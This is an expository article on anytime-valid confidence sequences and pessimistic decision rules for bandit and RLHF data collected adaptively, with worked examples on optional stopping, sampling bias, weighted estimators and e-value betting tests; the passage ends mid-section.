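# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for pessimistic decisions on adaptively collected data

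## How a pessimistic rule uses a confidence bound

A pessimistic decision rule chooses among options whose true values are unknown and must be estimated from limited data. It scores each option by a lower confidence bound, a number computed from the data that lies below the true value except with a small stated probability. It then picks the option with the highest bound, which may not be the one with the highest estimate. These rules suit problems where the data have already been collected and getting more would be slow, expensive or risky, such as choosing a treatment rule from trial records, a recommendation policy from server logs, or a language model from human ratings.

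The rule is reliable only if its bounds are valid. The usual bounds assume that the sample size was fixed before anyone looked at the data, and that earlier results did not influence later sampling. An experimenter who stops when the results look good violates the first assumption, and an algorithm that shifts its sampling towards whatever has worked so far violates the second. The standard solution is a confidence sequence, which is a sequence of intervals, one per sample size, that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. The error level α is the highest allowed probability that any of the intervals misses the true value.

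### Bandits, logs and RLHF

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which has several actions, or arms. Each pull of an arm returns a random reward whose mean is unknown, and the aim is to find the arm with the highest mean. In a contextual bandit, a context such as a patient's record or a user's history arrives before each action, and the best arm may depend on it. The aim is then to choose a policy π, a rule that maps contexts to actions. Its value Q(π) is the average reward it would earn on fresh contexts. An arm can be treated as the policy that always pulls it, so "option" can mean either an arm or a policy.

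A log is a record of contexts, actions and rewards. The logging policy is the rule that chose those actions, and a target policy is a rule whose value we want to know. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two uses of a log. Evaluation estimates the value of a given target policy, and learning searches for the best policy. Both depend on the propensities, which are the probabilities with which the logging policy chose each action. When an action's propensity is small, the log has few examples of it, so the estimate for any policy that relies on that action is noisy.

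*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls a learning problem offline when the learner has only a static dataset, and online when the learner's own actions generate the data. The two can overlap, because analysts later treat the logs of online algorithms as static datasets. Online bandit algorithms often follow optimism, the opposite of pessimism: they try the arm with the highest *upper* bound, because an arm with little data might turn out well. The log of such an algorithm is static by the time analysts use it, but its data were collected adaptively, meaning that earlier outcomes affected what was sampled next.

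Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of fitting language models to human preferences. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and label the better one. Developers fit a reward model that predicts those labels, then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They then repeat the cycle, since a single pass is rare in production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

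Many RLHF methods treat the problem as a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context and the response is the action (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In the online version described in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the current policy generates the responses for the next round of labels. The labels from round one therefore affect which responses annotators see in round two, so these data are also adaptively collected.

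### From an interval to a penalty

A fixed-sample confidence interval C(n) is computed for a single sample size n, chosen before anyone sees the data. It is guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α. This probability refers to the procedure, meaning that over many datasets of size n, at most a share α of the intervals miss the true value. A pessimistic rule uses the lower end of the interval.

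For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies that lower end, and its derivation is short. Let S be the sum over n pulls of each reward minus the true mean. For any λ > 0, the event S ≥ x is the same as the event exp(λS) ≥ exp(λx), and Markov's inequality bounds its probability by the expectation of exp(λS) divided by exp(λx). A single reward in [0,1] contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/8) to that expectation. The bound is therefore exp(nλ²/8 − λx), which is smallest at λ = 4x/n, where it equals exp(−2x²/n). Setting this equal to α, solving for x and dividing by n gives, with probability at least 1 − α:

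true mean ≥ sample mean − √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

The square root is the penalty, the amount subtracted from the estimate. The calculation treats n as a constant, and the best λ depends on n. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) states the general form of this argument, the Cramér–Chernoff bound, explicitly for a fixed time.

For example, arm A has 1,000 pulls and a mean of 0.60, and arm B has 10 pulls and a mean of 0.70, with both pull counts set in advance. With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0.

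| Arm | Pulls | Estimate | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.039 | 0.561 |
| B | 10 | 0.70 | 0.387 | 0.313 |

A greedy rule chooses B because it has the highest estimate, while the pessimistic rule chooses A. B may well be the better arm, but ten pulls are weak evidence of that, because an arm that returns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise averages 0.70 or more over ten pulls about 17% of the time.

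The greedy rule gets much worse with many arms. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with 1,000 arms whose rewards are 0 or 1. One arm has a true mean of 0.99 and 10,000 pulls in the dataset; the other 999 have true means of 0.01 and one pull each. Almost certainly, at least one bad arm returned 1 on its only pull and so has a sample mean of 1, while the good arm returned 0 at least once and has a lower sample mean. The greedy rule then picks a bad arm and loses 0.98 per pull on average. Subtracting Hoeffding's 5% penalty for a single pull, about 1.22, puts every bad arm below zero.

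Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the mechanism "spurious correlation". Each sample mean is right on average, but the greedy choice depends on the same noise as the estimates, so it tends to favor arms whose estimates are too high. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that for any loss ε below 0.3 and any number of pulls N of at least 500, there is a bandit with only two arms on which the greedy rule loses at least ε on average. On that bandit, the pessimistic rule's expected loss shrinks like 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors.

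In general form, the rule that Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) study in *Policy learning "without" overlap* is

π̂ = the option π that maximises Q̂(π) − R(π)

where Q̂(π) is the estimated value and R(π) the penalty. Often R(π) is a multiplier β times a measure of uncertainty; in the two-arm example the measure is 1/√n and β is about 1.22. The penalty has to differ between options to do any work. Subtracting the same large constant from every estimate is pessimistic in a sense, but, as Buckman and colleagues point out, it achieves nothing, because the ranking stays as it was.

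A penalty can also rank the options sensibly but give a useless bound on their values. The algorithm that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse has a factor of 2,000 under the square root, which is convenient for the proof. At α = 0.05, it would give arm A a penalty of about 2.96 and arm B one of about 29.6, on a reward scale one unit long. The rule would still choose A, but A's lower bound would be −2.36, which is below any possible reward. The constant therefore matters to anyone who wants to report the bound as well as act on it.

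### Why the loss is at most 2R(π*)

Write π* for the best option and π̂ for the one the rule picks. Suppose that every penalty covers its estimation error, so that Q̂(π) and Q(π) differ by at most R(π) for every option. Then three inequalities follow, one from the other:

- Q(π̂) ≥ Q̂(π̂) − R(π̂), because the penalty covers the error for the chosen option;
- Q̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ Q̂(π*) − R(π*), because the rule picked the highest score;
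- Q̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ Q(π*) − 2R(π*), because the penalty covers the error for the best option.

Chained together they give Q(π*) − Q(π̂) ≤ 2R(π*). The loss against the best option is at most twice that option's own penalty.

Only the best option's penalty remains in the bound, so it does not matter how badly the data cover a poor option. For the greedy rule, the same three steps leave R(π*) + R(π̂), and that rule tends to choose options with large errors. This is why guarantees for greedy learning usually require good data on every option, a condition that Jin and colleagues drop. They also show that the shortfall Q(π) − Q(π̂) is at most 2R(π) for any option π, not only the best. So if the data barely cover the best option but cover a near-best one well, the pessimistic rule does nearly as well as the near-best one.

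The three steps use coverage twice. They use the lower side for the chosen option, whose true value must not lie below its bound. Nobody knows beforehand which option the rule will choose, so the lower bounds must hold for all options at once. The steps use the upper side for the best option, whose true value must not exceed its estimate by more than the penalty. This only has to hold for one option, because the data do not affect which option is best.

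With K arms this makes K + 1 one-sided statements, and it is enough to give each an error level of α/(K + 1), since the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum. The 5% bounds in the table do not quite meet this standard. Each holds with probability 95%, but Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the pair only at 90%, and the upper side is not yet in the count. For an overall 5% the three statements get a third of that each. The penalties grow to 0.045 for A and 0.452 for B, the lower bounds fall to 0.555 and 0.248, and the rule still takes A. (With a large class of policies in place of two arms, β has to grow with the complexity of the class.)

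If A is the better arm, the bound on the pessimistic rule's loss is 2 × 0.045, or 0.09, compared with about 0.50 for the greedy choice of B. If B is the better arm, the bound is 0.90, which is almost uninformative. Since no reward exceeds 1 and A is worth at least 0.555, the loss is at most 0.445, which is still large. A pessimistic rule will pass over a good option that the log hardly covers, and the factor 2R(π*) accounts for the resulting loss.

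Even if only the lower bounds are guaranteed to hold, the chosen option is worth at least its own lower bound, 0.555 in the example, whichever option is best. Buckman and colleagues prove an inequality that explains why overestimates matter more than underestimates. The loss of any rule that maximises an estimate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not much underestimated, and the second is the largest overestimate among all options. A single bad overestimate can therefore mislead the choice. Using lower bounds that hold for every option removes the second term.

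Pessimism is not the best rule for every dataset. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider logs in which the logging policy pulled the best arm more than half the time. On such logs, choosing the most-pulled arm without looking at the rewards gives an expected loss that shrinks exponentially in the number of pulls. They prove that no single setting of the penalty lets the pessimistic rule match the best achievable rate both on these logs and on logs where the best arm was pulled less often. An analyst who knows that a competent operator produced the log has information that the confidence bound does not use.

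### Coverage for each n, and for all n

Every estimate and penalty in the proof is the one in hand when somebody applies the rule. Coverage last week is of no use, and neither is coverage at the sample size in the original plan if the decision came earlier. So the coverage statement has to hold at the moment of decision, and whether it does depends on the order of two phrases. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, set the two versions side by side. A fixed-sample interval satisfies

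for each n: with probability at least 1 − α, C(n) contains the true value

and a confidence sequence satisfies

with probability at least 1 − α: for all n, C(n) contains the true value.

When "for each n" is outside the probability, the bound may miss on a different 5% of possible datasets at each sample size. The datasets where it misses at n = 100 may only partly overlap with those where it misses at n = 200, so over a long run, the datasets where it misses at least once can have a total probability far above 5%. When "for all n" is inside the probability, that total is at most 5%.

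The fixed-sample guarantee is enough if someone fixes n in advance, but not if the moment of decision depends on the data. Suppose a team runs a default option known to be worth 0.60 and tests an alternative whose true value is 0.58. They recompute the alternative's lower confidence bound after every pull and switch the first time it exceeds 0.60. They can therefore switch only when the bound has failed by rising above the true value, and each check gives it another chance to fail. With two checks, the fixed-sample guarantee limits the chance of a wrong switch to 10%, and with twenty it gives no limit at all. The real chance is smaller because consecutive averages share most of their data, but the guarantee doesn't establish how much smaller. With a confidence sequence, the chance of ever making the wrong switch is at most 5%, however often the team looks.

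Let τ be the sample size at which we make the decision, chosen by any procedure that uses only the data so far. Such a τ is called a stopping time. If C(τ) misses the true value, then C(n) misses it for at least one n. For a confidence sequence, that happens with probability at most α, so C(τ) misses the true value with probability at most α too. A bound that keeps its guarantee at every stopping time is called anytime-valid. It permits optional stopping, which means using the data to choose when to stop or act.

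The converse also holds, so only a confidence sequence gives this protection. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a short proof. Suppose that a sequence of intervals has coverage 1 − α at every stopping time. Consider the stopping time that is the first n at which the interval misses the true value, or N if none has missed by then. Coverage at that time means that the probability of any miss up to N is at most α. This is true for every N, so the probability of a miss at any sample size is also at most α, and the sequence is therefore a confidence sequence. Howard and colleagues extend the equivalence to random times that are not stopping times, so an analyst may go back over a finished log and report the bound from the sample size at which it looked most favourable, without losing coverage.

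The pessimistic rule can replace each option's confidence bound with a confidence sequence, splitting α among the options as before. The loss is then at most 2R(π*) whenever the decision is made, with R(π*) evaluated at that time. Confidence sequences are still needed when the closing date is fixed. In an adaptive bandit, the total number of rounds may be fixed in advance, but the number of pulls of each arm still depends on the rewards, and each arm's penalty is calculated from its own number of pulls.

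## Checking whether a fixed-sample bound still holds

At any given sample size a confidence sequence is wider than a fixed-sample interval, so analysts should first check whether they need one. Three questions cover most cases:

- Would the decision have come at the same sample size if the results had been different? If not, the results help to determine when someone stops or acts.
- Would the logging policy have chosen each action with the same probability if earlier rewards had been different? If not, the data are adaptively collected.
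- Will anyone act on the bound again as the dataset grows? If so, several bounds may have to hold together.

The analyst can rarely answer these questions from the rewards alone. A record of 1,000 pulls looks the same whether the team planned 1,000 pulls or stopped there after a good week. The analyst has to read the protocol and the logging code, or ask the people who wrote them, who may work elsewhere. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) describes analysts who depend on logs from a production bandit that another team has tuned for its own purposes.

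### Stopping when the results look good

In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast false alarms accumulate when an analyst tests a true hypothesis after every new observation, each time at the 5% level. A 5% test rejects the true value when the 95% interval excludes it, so their figures also give the chance that a fixed-sample interval has missed at least once. Ludbrook, in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, a review from 2003, reproduces them:

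| Looks so far | Normal data | Binary data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The binary column starts lower because a few zeros and ones can't produce a significant result. If the true chance of a 1 is one half, even five identical outcomes have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, repeated the binary calculation with 10,000 simulated runs and got nearly the same figures. In those simulations, testing at the 1% level still gave a false alarm rate of 5.6% after 100 looks.

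If the looks were independent, ten of them would raise the false-alarm rate to 40% and a hundred to 99%. Consecutive looks share data, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between the running mean and the true mean, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any constant with probability one, so a team that keeps looking long enough will get a false alarm.

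Half of this problem affects a pessimistic rule, which overstates an option's value only when the lower bound is above the true value. For normal data, errors in the two directions are equally likely. A lower bound with a nominal error level of 2.5% therefore has at least an 18.7% chance of rising above the true value at some point in the first 100 looks.

Howard and colleagues compared fixed-sample intervals with confidence sequences over a longer horizon. In each of 10,000 replications, they simulated 100,000 draws that were +1 or −1 with equal probability. They then tracked the share of replications in which each kind of interval had already missed the true mean. One fixed-sample interval used the central limit theorem, with a half-width of 1.96 standard errors, and the other used Hoeffding's inequality, with a half-width of 2.72. The wider interval is less likely to miss at each look,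 but its width is still a constant number of standard errors, so it also misses eventually. For the confidence sequences, the cumulative chance of a miss stays at or below 5% by definition.

The team can still look early with its fixed-sample formula if it sets the number and timing of the looks in advance and uses a stricter level at each one. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that McPherson found that ten looks at a nominal level of 1.07% keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. He also insisted that the trial protocol should specify the looks beforehand.

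Unplanned extensions are harder to correct for. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team that computes an interval at the planned sample size, finds it inconclusive, and collects more data. The new sample size depends on the results, so the interval at that size loses its guarantee. Ludbrook's table gives a level of about 3% for each of two planned looks, but this team did not plan its second look and could still take a third.

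### Sampling that depends on the rewards

Now suppose the closing date is fixed and nobody looks early, but an algorithm decides which arm to pull, so each arm's pull count depends on its own rewards.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give an example that is small enough to work through by hand. Two arms return 0 or 1. The algorithm pulls each arm once and gives the third pull to the arm with the higher sample mean, or to arm 1 if they tie. If both true means are 0.5, arm 1 has three possible histories:

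| First pull of arm 1 | First pull of arm 2 | Probability | Pulls of arm 1 | Expected sample mean of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The overall average is 0.4375, which is 0.0625 too low. After a lucky first pull, arm 1 always gets a second pull, which tends to bring its sample mean back down. After an unlucky first pull, the algorithm may switch to arm 2 and leave arm 1's low sample mean uncorrected. For general true means μ₁ and μ₂, the bias of arm 1's sample mean is −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂.

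Nie and colleagues prove that, at any fixed date, every arm's sample mean is either too low on average or unbiased if the algorithm meets two conditions. First, raising an arm's sample mean, with everything else equal, never makes the algorithm pass over that arm. Second, when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which other arm it picks. Many common algorithms meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, ε-greedy (which follows the greedy rule but sometimes picks an arm at random) and upper-confidence-bound methods.

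The bias can be large in small samples. With two arms whose rewards had variance 1 and means 1.0 and 0.75, Nie and colleagues measured biases between −0.25 and −0.29 after eight rounds, depending on the algorithm. These biases are at least as large as the gap between the arms' means. The bias almost disappears in long runs under ε-greedy, but under the greedy rule it was still about −0.2 after 1,000 rounds because that rule can abandon an arm permanently.

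Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that covers early stopping as well. If N is the number of pulls of an arm when the experiment ends, the bias of its sample mean is

−Cov(sample mean, N) / E[N]

The derivation uses Wald's identity, which equates the expected sum of an arm's rewards with its true mean times E[N]. That sum is also the sample mean times N, so the covariance between the sample mean and N equals E[N] times the difference (true mean − expected sample mean). In the example above, the covariance is about 0.109 and E[N] is 1.75, so the bias is again −0.0625.

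An algorithm that pulls promising arms more often makes the covariance positive, so the bias is negative. Stopping on good results makes the covariance negative and the bias positive, because a high mean ends the experiment early and leaves N small. In an example from Shin and colleagues, an experiment stops at the first success on an arm. If the arm succeeds half the time, its sample mean at that point averages 0.69.

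Choosing which arm to report based on the results also biases the reported mean upwards. The effects can occur together, as in lil'UCB, an algorithm for finding the best arm. It samples by upper confidence bounds, which biases the mean downwards. It then stops once one arm has far more pulls than all the others combined and reports that arm, and both of these steps bias the mean upwards. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported arm's mean is always too high on average. Nie and colleagues' finding of downward bias doesn't apply here, because it holds for a fixed arm at a fixed date.

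### What the bias means for a pessimistic rule

A lower bound is more likely to fail when the estimate is too high, but errs on the safe side when it is too low, so some kinds of adaptivity are more dangerous for pessimistic decisions than others. A bandit that favours promising arms until a fixed date tends to give estimates that are too low. An ordinary experiment with equal allocation tends to give estimates that are too high if it is stopped when the results look good. The pessimistic rule also uses the results to choose among options, but splitting α among the options already allows for this.

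Downward bias does not guarantee a valid bound. Coverage depends on how often the error is large, so an estimate that is low on average can still exceed the true value by more than the penalty in over 5% of runs.

The downward bias also makes the 2R(π*) limit on the loss less reliable, because the limit can fail when the best option's estimate is too low by more than its penalty. Such an underestimate is more likely when the algorithm collecting the data stops sampling the best option after a few bad rewards. The chosen option may then be worth at least its lower bound even though the loss against the best option exceeds 2R(π*).

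Adaptive sampling can also move away from promising arms. For example, a trial might close recruitment to a treatment once it has shown a benefit and move the remaining patients to other arms. Even if the trial ends on a fixed date, each treatment's sample stops on a good result. If the trial leaves each arm after its first success, the sample mean of an arm that succeeds half the time averages about 0.69.

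Large samples don't necessarily help. The usual intervals of 1.64 or 1.96 standard errors assume that estimates are approximately normal. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) prove in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that under standard bandit algorithms the ordinary least squares estimator, which for simple arms is just the sample mean, does not become normal when no single arm is best. If two arms are equally good, more data doesn't identify a better one, so early luck can keep affecting how the algorithm divides the pulls, however long it runs. The division then stays correlated with the rewards, and intervals based on the normal approximation can cover the true value less often than they should.

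The case of "no single best arm" includes the standard null hypothesis of an experiment, that the new version is no better than the old one. The approximation can therefore fail under the hypothesis that defines the false alarm rate.

### Bounds for a fixed decision date

When sampling is adaptive but there is only one decision, on a fixed date, the bound has to hold only on that date. It must still account for the dependence between rewards and sampling, which requires only a small change to the Hoeffding argument.

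Let T be the fixed number of rounds, N the arm's number of pulls, and S the sum over those pulls of each reward minus the true mean. The algorithm chooses an arm before it sees the reward, so the expected change in S in the next round is zero whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a martingale. A round in which the algorithm pulls the arm contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/8) to the expectation of exp(λS), as before, and any other round contributes a factor of 1. The bound from T independent pulls therefore applies to S. Dividing by N gives, with probability at least 1 − α:

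true mean ≥ sample mean − √(T/N) · √( ln(1/α) / (2N) )

The penalty is the fixed-sample penalty times √(T/N). This costs little for an arm that received most of the pulls and a great deal for one that received few. Suppose that the earlier arms A and B, with 1,000 pulls and 10 pulls, had come from an adaptive bandit that ran for exactly 1,010 rounds. At α = 0.05 the penalties compare as follows:

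| Method | Penalty for A | Penalty for B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample bound (no guarantee here) | 0.039 | 0.387 |
| Martingale bound at round 1,010 | 0.039 | 3.89 |
| α split equally over all 1,010 possible pull counts | 0.070 | 0.704 |
| Fixed-sample bound on a held-out half of the pulls | 0.055 | 0.547 |

Splitting α works because of a construction that Shin and colleagues use, in which every reward an arm would ever return is listed before the experiment begins. The algorithm's choices then determine only how far down the list the experiment gets, so a bound that holds at every position also holds at the last one reached. Even when the closing date is fixed, a penalty that depends only on N needs this stronger guarantee, but a penalty that also uses T does not. The guarantee is still worth having for B, whose martingale bound is useless.

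Teams that control data collection can hold out some of the data. Nie and colleagues suggest taking two samples from the chosen arm each time, giving one to the algorithm and keeping the other for estimation. The algorithm doesn't use the held-out rewards, so the number of pulls doesn't depend on them, and the ordinary fixed-sample bound is valid for the held-out half. The bound fails if someone looks at that half to decide when to stop.

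Many analysts weight the rewards instead. In each round, the inverse-propensity-weighted (IPW) estimator divides the observed reward by the arm's propensity if the algorithm chose that arm, and records zero otherwise. An arm with true mean μ and propensity e is chosen with probability e and contributes μ/e on average when chosen, so its expected contribution is μ. The average over T rounds is therefore unbiased even if the propensities change with the results, as long as they are *predictable*, meaning that the history fixes them before the current observation arrives.

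The drawback is noise, because a reward with a propensity of 0.01 is multiplied by 100. In the ε-greedy simulations of Nie and colleagues, this kind of weighting gave a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the biased sample mean. The augmented version (AIPW) reduces the noise with a prediction of each reward. In the form given in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026), the estimator adds the prediction times 1 − 1/e, where e is the propensity, when the algorithm chose the arm, and the whole prediction when it did not. The prediction must use only earlier data. The added term then averages zero, so a poor prediction can increase the noise but cannot introduce bias.

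Even an unbiased estimate may be far from normal if a few rounds with small propensities dominate it. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) solves this by reweighting the AIPW terms to control how much each adds to the variance. A term's variance is roughly proportional to 1/e, where e is the propensity, so weights proportional to √e, for example, make the contributions about equal. The resulting statistic is asymptotically normal, so an analyst can again subtract 1.64 standard errors to get an approximate 95% lower bound. When an algorithm updates in batches, the batched least squares estimator of Zhang and colleagues also restores approximate normality.

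The reweighted intervals suit a large adaptive experiment that ends on a planned date. They rely on a large-sample approximation, and Molitor lists the work of Hadad and colleagues among methods whose guarantees hold only at a sample size fixed in advance. If the team checks the intervals every week, false alarms accumulate as they do with ordinary intervals.

Weighting also requires a logging policy that randomises. As Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out, upper-confidence-bound algorithms choose an action with certainty given the past, so all other actions have a propensity of zero and their weights are undefined. The martingale bound on the sample mean still applies to logs from these algorithms. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, which allows weighting if the analyst can calculate those probabilities.

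### Decisions that recur

A team may make decisions on a growing dataset on dates that don't depend on the results. Suppose it assigns options at random in fixed proportions and reviews the lower bounds on the first of each month for a year. Each bound on its own fails with probability at most 5%, so the expected number of failures for any one option is at most 0.6 over the twelve reviews. If only the average quality of the decisions matters, fixed-sample bounds are good enough.

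Twelve bounds with an error level of α each aren't enough if one failure does lasting damage, for instance because a wrongly adopted option stays in place. All twelve then have to hold at the same time. Giving each an error level of α/12 achieves this but makes the Hoeffding penalty about 35% larger. If the team hasn't planned a last review, it has no number to divide α by and needs a confidence sequence.

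This month's decision often changes what the team collects next month, so the data become adaptive too, as in repeated rounds of RLHF. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe another case, gated deployment, in which a team monitors a candidate policy while a bandit algorithm is running and deploys the candidate as soon as the evidence shows that it beats the current policy. The results then affect both the sampling and the date of the decision.

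### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians think a stopping rule should not affect the analysis. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, a review of Peter Armitage's book of the same name, Anscombe (1963) argued that error rates under repeated use are the wrong basis for interpreting data. He recommended the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each candidate value.

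Suppose an arm has returned seven successes in ten pulls. The likelihood of a true mean μ is proportional to μ⁷(1 − μ)³, whether the team planned to make ten pulls or to stop at the seventh success. A Bayesian analyst multiplies this by a prior for μ and gets the same posterior in both cases. Adaptive sampling does not change the posterior either, because the propensities depend on the history and not directly on μ. On this view, an analyst can take a lower bound from the posterior at any time without correcting for the stopping rule or the adaptive sampling.

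The argument about the posterior is correct, but it guarantees coverage only on average over the prior. Suppose the true value is drawn from the prior and the analyst stops whenever they like. Whatever data they have seen by then, the posterior probability that a 95% credible interval contains the true value is 95%. The interval therefore contains the true value 95% of the time, averaged over draws from the prior. For a particular true value, the coverage can be much lower.

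With a very wide prior, the 95% credible interval for normal data is almost the same as the fixed-sample interval. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated that if the true effect is zero, and an analyst checks the interval after each of 100 observations and stops when it excludes zero, the analyst will be wrong in about 37% of runs. Coverage averaged over the prior is still 95% because a very wide prior makes effects near zero rare.

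Whether average coverage is enough depends on where the prior comes from. A company that has run thousands of similar experiments can estimate how often effects of each size occur, and the posterior bound then controls the error rate across future experiments of the same kind. A hospital considering one new treatment rule has no such record. If it wants protection whatever the true value is, it needs a bound with coverage at every possible value.

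### The guarantee each situation requires

When the decision is a choice among several options, the guarantee in each row has to hold for all of them together.

| Situation | Guarantee required |
|---|---|
| Sampling ignores the rewards, and there is one decision at a preset sample size | Fixed-sample bound |
| Sampling ignores the rewards, and there are J looks or decisions on preset dates | J fixed-sample bounds that hold together, for example at α/J each |
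| Sampling ignores the rewards, and the results affect when someone stops or acts | Confidence sequence |
| Sampling depends on the rewards, and there is one decision on a preset date | Martingale bound at that date, or a bound valid at every pull count; a reweighted interval if a large-sample approximation is acceptable |
| Sampling depends on the rewards, and the results affect when someone stops or acts | Confidence sequence that allows predictable sampling |
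| Decisions recur with no planned end, and one failure would do lasting damage | Confidence sequence, which must allow predictable sampling if earlier decisions affect later data |
| The prior describes a real population of similar problems, and only the average error rate matters | Posterior lower bound, at any stopping time |

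## Building a confidence sequence from e-values

To build a confidence sequence, the analyst tests every value that the unknown mean could have and keeps the values that the data have not ruled out. Each test has to stay valid however often the analyst looks. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. For each candidate value m, form the hypothesis that the true mean is m.
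2. Compute a running measure of the evidence against m. It starts at 1 and, if m is the true mean, is never expected to rise.
3. Reject m once the measure reaches 1/α.
4. After each observation, report the values of m that have survived.

### E-values

The evidence in step 2 comes from e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α under the hypothesis. If the probability were greater, those cases alone would add more than α × 1/α = 1 to the expected value. At α = 0.05, the threshold 1/α is 20.

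We can think of an e-value as the payout of a bet that costs 1. If the hypothesis is true, the bet pays at most 1 on average, so a payout of 20 is unlikely.

Likelihood ratios are a standard example of e-values. A likelihood ratio divides the probability of the data under some alternative by their probability under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the ratio's expected value is the sum, over possible datasets, of the probability under the hypothesis times the ratio. The probability under the hypothesis cancels, leaving a sum of probabilities under the alternative, which is at most 1.

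### Ville's inequality

Markov's inequality covers a single look at a single e-value. For repeated looks, the analyst multiplies e-values together as the data arrive. Let E(t) be the e-value from observation t, and suppose that it is valid given the past, meaning that its expected value is at most 1 whatever the history up to t − 1. The running product is

M(t) = E(1) × E(2) × … × E(t), with M(0) = 1.

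Given the history, the expected value of M(t) is at most M(t − 1). A non-negative process that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test supermartingale. If the expected value always equals M(t − 1), the process is also a test martingale. M(t) can be read as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and reinvests everything in each new bet.

Ville's inequality extends Markov's to the whole path. If the hypothesis is true,

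the probability that M(t) ≥ 1/α for some t is at most α.

The proof stops the process at its first crossing. For any horizon N, let τ be the first sample size at which M reaches 1/α, or N if M has not reached it by then. A gambler who plays until τ and then stops betting has wealth that is never expected to rise before τ and is constant afterwards, so the final wealth, M(τ), has expectation at most 1. M(τ) is therefore an e-value, and the probability that it is at least 1/α is at most α. M(τ) is at least 1/α exactly when M reaches 1/α by N, so the probability of a crossing by N is at most α. This holds for every N, and letting N grow gives the result.

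### A test worked by hand

To test the hypothesis that an arm's success rate is at most 0.5, the analyst starts with wealth 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. If the true rate is p, the expected multiplier is 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p, which is at most 1 under the hypothesis. The wealth is therefore a test supermartingale, and the analyst can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level when the wealth reaches 20.

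| Results so far | Wealth | Reject? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 successes | 17.1 | No |
| 8 successes | 25.6 | Yes |
| 10 trials, with one failure among the first eight | 19.2 | No |
| 11 trials, with one failure among the first eight | 28.8 | Yes |

Whether the analyst can reject depends on when the failure occurs. If it comes ninth or tenth, the wealth reaches 25.6 after the eighth trial, and the analyst can reject then. The wealth still ends at 19.2 after ten trials, but the rejection stands because Ville's inequality bounds the probability, under the null, that the wealth ever reaches the threshold.

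A test planned for exactly ten trials would reject a success rate of 0.5 after nine successes, since that rate produces nine or more only 1.1% of the time. The betting test may need one more trial, but it lets us check the results after each one.

The multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 are likelihood ratios comparing a success rate of 0.75 with one of 0.5, since 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the true rate is 0.75, the logarithm of the wealth rises by 0.131 per trial on average, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 23 trials. If the true rate is 0.6, the logarithm falls by 0.034 per trial on average, and the wealth tends to zero even though the hypothesis is false. Smaller stakes, with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, would make the wealth grow in that case and reach 20 after about 150 trials. All these bets are valid, so a poor choice of stake only makes the test less likely to reject a false hypothesis.

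### From tests to a lower confidence bound

To test another candidate value m, the analyst multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(X − m) after each reward X, where λ is the stake. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, the multiplier is 1.5 for a success and 0.5 for a failure, as before. The analyst tracks wealth separately for each m.

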